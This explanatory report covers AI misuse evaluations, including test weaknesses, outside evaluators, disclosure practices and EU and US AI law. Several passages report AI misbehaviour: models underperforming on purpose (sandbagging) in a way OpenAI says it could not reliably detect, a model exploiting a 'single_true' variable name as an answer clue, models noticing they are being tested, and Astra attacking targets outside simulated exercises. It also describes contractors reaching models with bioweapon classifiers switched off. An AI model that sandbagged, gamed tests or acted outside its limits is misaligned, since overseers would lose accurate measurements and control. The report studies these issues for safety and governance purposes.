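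OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before release. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's own best methods had not done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

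The gpt-oss study may have overstated the model's advantage over its rivals, because it strengthened only gpt-oss. On the other hand, it could test only the methods available in 2025, and people can keep improving a downloaded model for years. The reassuring result also depended on gpt-oss being fairly weak. If a model already exceeds a capability threshold with its refusals off, its developer can't use this argument to justify releasing it.

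Developers might try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. But when OpenAI cut several sets of biology data roughly in half for gpt-oss, the model still did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. More thorough filtering might work better, though it could make a model less useful to biologists.

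Misuse testing of open-weight models is still uneven. Zhang argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the misuser unstated or describe them inconsistently, and that this matters most for open-weight models because nobody can undo their release. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper from August, proposes that developers report how a model behaves under realistic misuse and how much effort it takes to bypass its safety training. It also proposes that they report whether they repeated the tests after later changes, because a modified copy may not keep the original's safe behaviour.

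Two government institutes, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading closed models from the United States. Defenders can use such comparisons to estimate how soon criminals may have a given ability. The comparisons don't prevent a release, however. Zhang notes that governments regard withholding a model's parameters as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

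### The route that Anthropic overlooked

Safeguards can also fail because a developer forgets to apply them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not applied its blocking classifiers for biological weapons to one route to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers were missing from platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people with access generated around 133 million exchanges on these platforms from May 2025 until April 2026.

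A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside suppliers had vetted them, and Anthropic says many suppliers "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". It thinks a misuser could probably have got a job testing the models for dangerous behaviour.

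When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from planned safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmful and legitimate uses, but no clear misuse.

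This makes a serious incident unlikely, though the conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 could recognise disguised requests. To estimate how many it missed, staff would need to read a sample of the conversations it didn't flag. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, because the earlier Risk Report did not cover these platforms. The company now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about.

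A few contractors also exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them direct access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic had restricted access to this model, but the contractors never had to pass the checks that approved customers do. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of the problem.

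Anthropic could have tested its public service perfectly and still missed both failures. Mowshowitz observes that when somebody gets past a company's classifiers, there is a good chance they avoided them rather than defeated them. An assessment therefore needs to list everyone who can reach the model, including staff, contractors, cloud customers and outside testers, and check which safeguards apply to each. Some of these people need weaker safeguards to do their work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic asks organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

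### The cost to legitimate researchers and defenders

Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests. In SecureBio's test, Astra's safeguards blocked 4.7 per cent of harmless biology requests, compared with 1 per cent for Sol's.

This matters because nearly all biologists have legitimate aims. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 biology requests are harmful. At SecureBio's rates, Sol's safeguards would stop about 66 of the harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Astra's would stop about 83 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, so the company would block about 17 more harmful requests and 3,700 more harmless ones. The number of harmless requests blocked could be lower in practice, because everyday questions may be easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test. Blocking more requests may still be worthwhile if one of those 17 could have contributed to an epidemic, but it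 would be much less worthwhile if the person could have got the same help elsewhere.

Cybersecurity safeguards may obstruct the people who would have stopped an attack. Before Astra's release, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt work with no apparent connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, answered that the same abilities could make attackers more effective if released without appropriate safeguards.

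The developers' main answer is vetted access. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed every task in OpenAI's test of finding, analysing and repairing software flaws. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's restricted programme, Project Glasswing, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Developers can also make their public safeguards more precise, and Anthropic loosened the biology restrictions on one of its public models this year.

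Vetting works best for people who already belong to a recognised organisation. OpenAI's biology programme accepts organisations, so an independent researcher may be unable to get access. Its cybersecurity programme also accepts individuals, but OpenAI is expanding it in stages and restricts access from places it considers high-risk. A volunteer who maintains widely used software could be waiting for approval while criminals use an open-weight model to look for flaws in that software.

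Timm and colleagues point out that a misuser stopped by one company can look for a less protected model. Strict safeguards on Astra may therefore inconvenience honest users more than criminals if they block help that is also available from a model whose safeguards are easy to break. They are easier to justify for abilities that only Astra and a few well-protected models have, such as breaking into a hardened browser, because a misuser can't get the same help from a less protected model.

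## How far can the results be trusted?

Krueger (2026), a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons on 2 February that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Krueger added that nobody should expect any amount of investment to change this soon. Krueger was talking about future systems that would outperform people at everything, but Zhang, who surveyed developers' threat actors, applies the remark to the misuse tests that developers already run.

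One convincing success shows that a model can help with an attack. To show that it can't, testers would have to rule out every wording, scaffold, budget and set of tools that somebody might use, and they have time for only a few. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. Testers who make 300 independent attempts have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing a success. If the public then makes a million attempts, about 100 will succeed.

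Even without proof that a model is safe, a developer can have good evidence that it is, particularly if the model is weak. The other half of Krueger's remark also needs a qualification, because a success shows danger only if the task resembles the harm and the model solved it as the testers intended.

### Tests that become too easy

OpenAI retired two saturated cyber tests, an internal set of hacking exercises and CVE-Bench. When a model solves nearly everything in a test, testers learn that it is at least as able as the hardest question requires, but not how much more it can do. They can't use the test to rule out a higher level of danger or to tell whether the next model is better.

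Replacement tests may be informative for only one or two models, even when they take specialists months to write. SRE-Bench first appeared in OpenAI's results for Astra, and the model solved all but two of the benchmark's 262 challenges within four attempts. Astra also got full marks on ExploitBench, although contamination may have inflated that score.

Replacing a test also makes new results impossible to compare with earlier ones, unless the developer runs its older models on the new test. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how fast the ability is growing, and the developer needs to know this to prepare safeguards in time.

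Faulty questions can instead make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI stopped using one older test of research skills after a review found that some of the problems had no solution under the test conditions. If 10 of 100 problems are impossible, a perfect model scores 90 per cent, and readers may think it still has something to learn. If successive models all scored about 90 per cent, progress would seem to have stopped.

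### Clues in the test software

OpenAI's retired protein-binding test shows how a small oversight can change what a test measures. Each question offered five candidate proteins, exactly one of which bound to the target. OpenAI didn't tell the model how many were correct, but some interim versions worked it out from a variable name in the software that included "single_true".

The clue that exactly one protein is correct makes guessing much easier. Without it, a model has to name the right set of proteins from 32 possible answers, including "none", and a blind guess succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. The clue cuts the possible answers to five and raises the success rate to 20 per cent. OpenAI's indicative threshold for the test was 30 per cent, so a model could have reached two-thirds of the threshold by guessing alone.

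The final versions of Astra scored zero, so the clue doesn't seem to have helped them. But the zero is hard to interpret, because picking one protein at random would have scored higher. The score probably reflects Astra's approach to the question as well as its knowledge of proteins.

OpenAI found the problem by reading transcripts of the models at work. The scores alone would not have revealed it, since a model can get the same result by exploiting a clue as by understanding the subject. But reading transcripts takes time, and a developer under pressure to release a model has more reason to investigate a surprisingly high score than one comfortably below a threshold.

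### Tests that stand in for the harm

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon by letting them make one, so evaluators use safer tasks, called proxies. They assume that a model's performance on these is some evidence of how much it would help with the dangerous task.

Another test that OpenAI is retiring relied on a particularly weak proxy. Models designed DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to certain proteins, and a second AI system predicted how well each design would work. No one checked the designs in a laboratory. OpenAI noticed that as models improved, it would become harder to tell whether they were getting better at biology or just learning to reproduce the second system's mistakes.

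The newer tests use results from real experiments, which removes that problem, but they still measure harmful ability only indirectly. One concerns a well-studied human protein, and another viruses that infect bacteria, not people. OpenAI acknowledges that neither is directly a threat. Because the tasks are easier than open-ended design, a low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A model could become very good at predicting mutations in bacterial viruses and still be unable to design anything dangerous.

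Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how good a proxy is. Researchers would describe each task along several dimensions, calculate how similar the tasks are, and check whether people's results on one predict their results on others like it. Only a proxy that passed this check would count as evidence about a less similar, dangerous task. For example, a proxy might pass if it explained more than 25 per cent of the variation in results on tasks it was not fitted to. This would be better than guesswork, but it would leave up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody could check the final extrapolation from harmless tasks to the harmful one.

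Proxies in cybersecurity can also fail because they measure something attackers don't need. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) discuss phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal money or passwords. Researchers had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw attacks fall suddenly that spring and attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away website addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the attackers. They also mention a theory that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test that rewards fluent writing measures a skill those scammers don't need.

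They conclude that a risk assessment should measure not only capability but also how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage they would do. When they assessed AI assistants that answer attackers' technical questions this way, they found that the models usually complied but were only moderately accurate, and they rated the risk as moderate. Those ratings date from January 2025, before agents could carry out long attacks, and the UK's cyber security agency has since seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Their argument about bottlenecks still applies to new tests, but a year without attacks is only weak evidence that the next year will be the same.

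### Thresholds based on a few experts' opinions

A developer must also decide what score should cause concern. For High ability in biology, OpenAI could give the same questions to human experts and use their scores. It has no such comparison for the Critical level, because no existing model is known to have reached it, so it relied partly on its survey of 14 outside experts for three of its newest tests.

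Fourteen experts is a small sample, but that may not be the main problem. On the test with the human protein, the threshold is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. Suppose the experts' suggestions averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95 per cent interval for the average opinion among such experts would then be about 0.48 to 0.72, and Astra's score would still be below it.

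The larger uncertainty is whether experts can know the answer. None of them has seen how a model would score when it first became able to help design a new threat, so they could all be wrong in the same direction, and surveying 140 of them would not fix that. They may also disagree with one another. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, that found wide disagreement among specialists about how much AI increases biological risk.

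The threshold for the test on bacterial viruses has a firmer basis than the other two, because OpenAI also calculated how well a simple method could predict new mutations from those that had recurred in other experiments. This gives a fixed baseline for comparison, although a model that beats it is not necessarily dangerous.

Developers could make such thresholds more credible by setting them before testing a model. A threshold set in advance may still be wrong, but nobody can move it after seeing an inconvenient result. Zhang makes a similar proposal for descriptions of the threat actor, and compares it to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial.

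### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

A model can also mislead testers by deliberately underperforming in a test, which is called sandbagging. It might do this if it had learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions or further training. Testers would then underestimate its ability, while a misuser might get its full effort in ordinary use.

Current models can underperform when told to. When OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, their accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A drop of that size could change a test's outcome. It would have taken Astra's unadjusted score on TroubleshootingBench, one of the High biology tests, from 48.4 per cent to below the threshold of 36.4 per cent. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch the model if it covertly tried to underperform.

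This finding shows what Astra can do when instructed. It doesn't show that Astra underperforms of its own accord, but it does make low scores harder to trust. When a model scores surprisingly low, testers already have to consider a faulty test, poor elicitation and a real weakness. They now also have to consider sandbagging, which they can't reliably rule out. The problem is worst for results just below a threshold, because a small amount of underperformance could have kept the model from crossing it.

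A separate problem is that a model may recognise an artificial situation and behave differently, without intending to hide anything. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception by AI models, found that Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent of samples at the high setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo didn't regard Astra's low rate of bad behaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

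Apollo was testing for deception, but tests of refusals have the same weakness. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when they look like part of a test, its measured refusal rate will overstate the protection the public gets. Tests of ability are less affected, provided the model still performs as well as it can.

Awareness of being tested may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra into simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules forbade its use. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these results overstate the danger in real use. But the institute pointed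 out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

OpenAI tries to reduce the problem of models recognising tests by replaying real tasks. It took about 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, had Astra and Sol continue each from the same point, and compared how often a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests. It received 53 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, and about 57 per cent fewer when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had mentioned being tested. Astra's lower rate therefore doesn't seem to depend on awareness that the models expressed. OpenAI can't leave out tasks where a model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

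Replaying real tasks would be harder in misuse testing, because real requests for help with weapons are rare and a convincing imitation may have to contain dangerous details.

### What outside testers can check

Developers design and run most of these tests, choose the thresholds and then decide whether to sell the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues for involving outsiders, who can confirm a company's claims and notice what its staff have missed. Outside testers have done both. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which complicates OpenAI's account of Astra, and SecureBio's early results on GPT-6.2 Astra showed that one layer of protection had almost disappeared.

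Outside testers often have little time, however. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could run large numbers of tests and see the model's reasoning on only two of those days. It also had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of an older model. The AI Security Institute reported that limited time had made its work on whether people can monitor Astra less thorough, and that it had not finished testing Astra as an agent on that question.

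Testers' technical access can also be incomplete. The institute had planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning in its cyber evaluations, but up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing in long simulated attacks. SecureBio and Apollo tested pre-release versions, and a model's behaviour can change in the final weeks before release. Most of these limits make testers more likely to miss a real danger than to report a false one. If a group finds a serious problem in three days, the developer should take it seriously, but finding none in that time is only mildly reassuring.

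Some testers also need permission to publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR had good access, including to Sol's unedited reasoning and to a version with fewer restrictions, and it disclosed the approval requirement at the top of the post. It also warned that its estimate of how long a task Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR chose to handle the data. A company may approve a post without changing anything, but readers can't tell what the tester would have written if it hadn't needed approval.

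### The arrangements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a place to work and use of internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't veto these assessments, but the company can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

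Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. SecureBio's work bears more directly on misuse than METR's because SecureBio specialises in biological risk, while METR's recent work with developers has mostly been about what AI agents might do without anyone misusing them.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, because if a company releases a new model every two months, an assessment published six weeks late may describe a model that customers are about to stop using.

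In September, after Anthropic's chief executive proposed METR as a check on the company, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't a meaningful one, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. According to Gyges, an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

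The October terms partly answer this criticism, because a group that can publish without a veto can embarrass a company even if it can't give orders. But Anthropic still grants the access voluntarily. The chief executive had compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its regulator to leave. Anthropic's own standard of independence, that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, covers financial ties but not friendships or shared offices. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them know one another, so a stricter rule could leave a company with hardly anyone to invite.

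Access alone won't make the assessments reliable. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders can't easily repeat a judgement that six people reach inside a company using documents nobody else can see.

### How much should developers publish?

A full account of a misuse evaluation would help a misuser, because it would include the hardest questions and their answers, the steps where a model helped most, and the requests that got past the safeguards. OpenAI therefore writes an internal Safeguards Report and publishes a summary. It keeps its detailed biological threat scenarios private but has shown those for the High level to selected outsiders for comment. After Astra broke into a browser and an operating system, OpenAI told the affected software makers but withheld the products' names, because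 some users might not yet have installed a fix.

Secrecy also helps to keep a test valid, since unpublished questions are unlikely to be in a model's training data. But it prevents the public from checking whether questions such as those in OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test are good.

Vaccaro and colleagues complain that developers reduce many red-teaming exercises to brief summaries that nobody can reproduce. Summaries can also mislead without containing anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and added that the effect might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested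 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A developer could summarise a misuse result near a threshold in the same way.

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Only the first reason protects the public, and readers of a redacted paragraph can't tell which one applied.

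METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know whether the missing material matters.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers register the design of a sensitive trial with a national AI institute before collecting data. Independent specialists would review the methods, and only approved people could read the plan. Registration would prevent researchers from quietly dropping an unwelcome outcome, and restricted access would keep the protocol from misusers. The proposal depends on the institute having enough staff to review trials quickly, and it would leave the public relying on government officials instead of companies.

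Developers could publish many of the details that readers need without giving much help to a misuser. These include how many people or attempts a test involved, how long the testers had, how much they spent on each task, how often the model refused, and how the developer chose its threshold. OpenAI already publishes much of this for Astra, which is why outsiders can find weaknesses in its tests. Some results are harder to publish safely, because even a score alone can help a misuser. When FAR.AI published what it cost to find a way past each company's safeguards, it showed customers, regulators and potential misusers which models were poorly protected.

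## What do laws and official guidance require?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets different rules for a company that sells an AI chemistry tutor to schools in Europe and for the developer of the underlying model. The company has to consider what pupils might do with the tutor, while the developer has to consider what an attacker might do with the model.

### Products and models in the EU AI Act

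Many of the EU AI Act's rules for products depend on intended purpose, which *Article 3* defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", based on the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Which rules apply therefore depends partly on how a company describes its product. For example, an AI tutor that its maker offers for assessing what pupils have learned counts as high-risk, while one that only explains homework may not.

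The maker of a high-risk product has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". For an AI tutor, an obvious case is pupils getting it to write their coursework. A criminal who wants help with a weapon might count too, but could go straight to the underlying model instead.

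The Act therefore sets separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that at least equal those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact, for example by harming public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The definition does not depend on the developer's stated purpose for the model.

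Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities supervise other AI systems.

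### What the Code of Practice requires of a test

The EU AI Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code that independent experts finished in July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers should assess and reduce systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

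Companies that sign always have to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers;
- loss of human control over a model.

Developers also have to look for other systemic risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code covers help that lets more people attempt an attack or makes an attack more damaging, so developers can't test only how much a model helps novices. The Code also lists manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months earlier.

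The Code's rule on elicitation resembles the one Anthropic adopted in 2025 and later dropped. Testers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the developer's risk scenarios, and give the model tools like those it will have in real products. The developer writes the scenarios, so it could make the test weaker by imagining a lone beginner instead of a criminal group with $1 million. But the Code separately requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which limits how much weaker the test can get.

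Testers must have relevant expertise, adequate computing power, enough time and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. Apollo had three days with Astra. This doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are not a fixed minimum and Apollo could prepare tests beforehand, but it is far less time than Samwald and colleagues intended.

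Developers need outside evaluators as well as their own, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The model must score no higher than the other one on relevant tests and create no materially different route to harm. The second is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. That developer must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

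After release, the developer must also give some independent evaluators free access, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

For each of the four risks, developers must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must leave a safety margin for poor elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail, but the Code doesn't specify how large.

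Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report with all the relevant results, an account of how it elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples could reveal problems that don't show up in a score. For example, if a model refused a fifth of the questions, five samples would include at least one refusal about 67 per cent of the time. The AI Office can also ask for more samples. Developers only have to publish summaries, and only when these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

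The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, and the list includes none of the major Chinese developers. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act, but they have to demonstrate their compliance in another way.

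Signing the Code doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. The chapter that xAI signed requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", yet FAR.AI estimated in July 2026 that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58. The Code doesn't define "sufficiently robust", so the AI Office would have to decide whether xAI had met the requirement.

### Enforcement since August 2026

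The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't punish breaches until a year later. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

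The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions, and it prefers technical talks with developers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received these requests, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been and how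 they had changed their practices in response.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it. The changes delay the rules for high-risk systems, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, but also bring misuse testing further into product law. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

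A provider can break this ban without intending anyone to make such material. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and lack adequate safeguards. Providers must consider foreseeable ways around the safeguards that don't require significant technical changes to the system. A company that sells image software for holiday photographs therefore still needs to test what a person could produce by using it for something else.

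### Disclosure laws in California and New York

American states have mostly required developers to publish what they do, without specifying how to test. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations.

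These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

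New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it closely into line with California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Some differences remain:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has happened |
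| Main state body | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Department of Financial Services oversees developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law sets a standard for the quality of a misuse test. Developers have to describe their methods, but don't have to test a helpful-only model, give testers a minimum amount of time or reach a particular level of elicitation. In principle, a company that promised a weak test, ran it and published the result would be in less legal danger than one that promised a strong test and didn't run it. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law doesn't include this ban.

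Short reporting deadlines help only if someone recognises an incident. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but did not grasp how serious it was. If a 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer decides an incident has happened, it would not have started then.

Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. KPMG (2026) suggests that the state laws could together become a national standard in practice, since Congress has not passed one.

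### Federal attempts to override the states

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* reports that the federal government doesn't regulate the development of frontier models. The government has also opposed state efforts to do so, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Those laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

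Two drafts in Congress would override state laws while adding federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one of them, a House proposal from June that one safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The proposal would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, although one of its two sponsors was a Democrat.

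Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators went further in September, seeking a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so the next Congress may agree on different terms.

### NIST's guidance and the government testers

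NIST's draft guidance on managing misuse risk, AI 800-1, is closer to a manual for misuse evaluation than either state law is. NIST issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The draft covers anticipating how people might misuse a model, measuring the risk, managing it before release and responding to misuse afterwards. The guidance is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule unless it has promised elsewhere to follow it.

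CAISI, the American government's testing body, is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both began by testing companies' models through voluntary agreements, and neither started with the power to license a model or stop its release. They can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, but for a closed model they depend on the developer for early access and for versions with fewer safeguards. The European AI Office can legally demand access to a model, though it has less experience running such tests.

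### From legal text to company policy

Companies turn these rules into compliance documents, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both Californian and European law. It defines a severe risk as one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower bar than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But for cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, the top two of its three levels largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. The law has therefore lowered the amount of harm that OpenAI defines as severe, but has not noticeably lowered the level of capability at which the company acts.

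The document fits the Code loosely in a few places. The Code requires outside evaluations with narrow exceptions, while OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outside input, though several outside groups did test Astra. The Code also requires measurable levels for manipulation, but OpenAI gives none, arguing that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence campaigns than testing beforehand. This is reasonable, since such a campaign depends on many accounts and messages that a test may not reproduce, but the Code doesn't exempt manipulation for that reason.

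The highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's May document has almost the same wording as Critical, the level OpenAI concluded in September that Astra had reached. The Code requires at least one level that the model hasn't reached, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth level. The public document only summarizes what the AI Office receives, so the full version may already address some of these points.

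Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sets out capability levels for assessing these risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate, voluntary document, so Anthropic can loosen a voluntary promise, as it did in February 2026, without necessarily changing its commitments under the law. Readers have to compare the two documents to see which promises a state could enforce.

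### Should the law prescribe how developers test?

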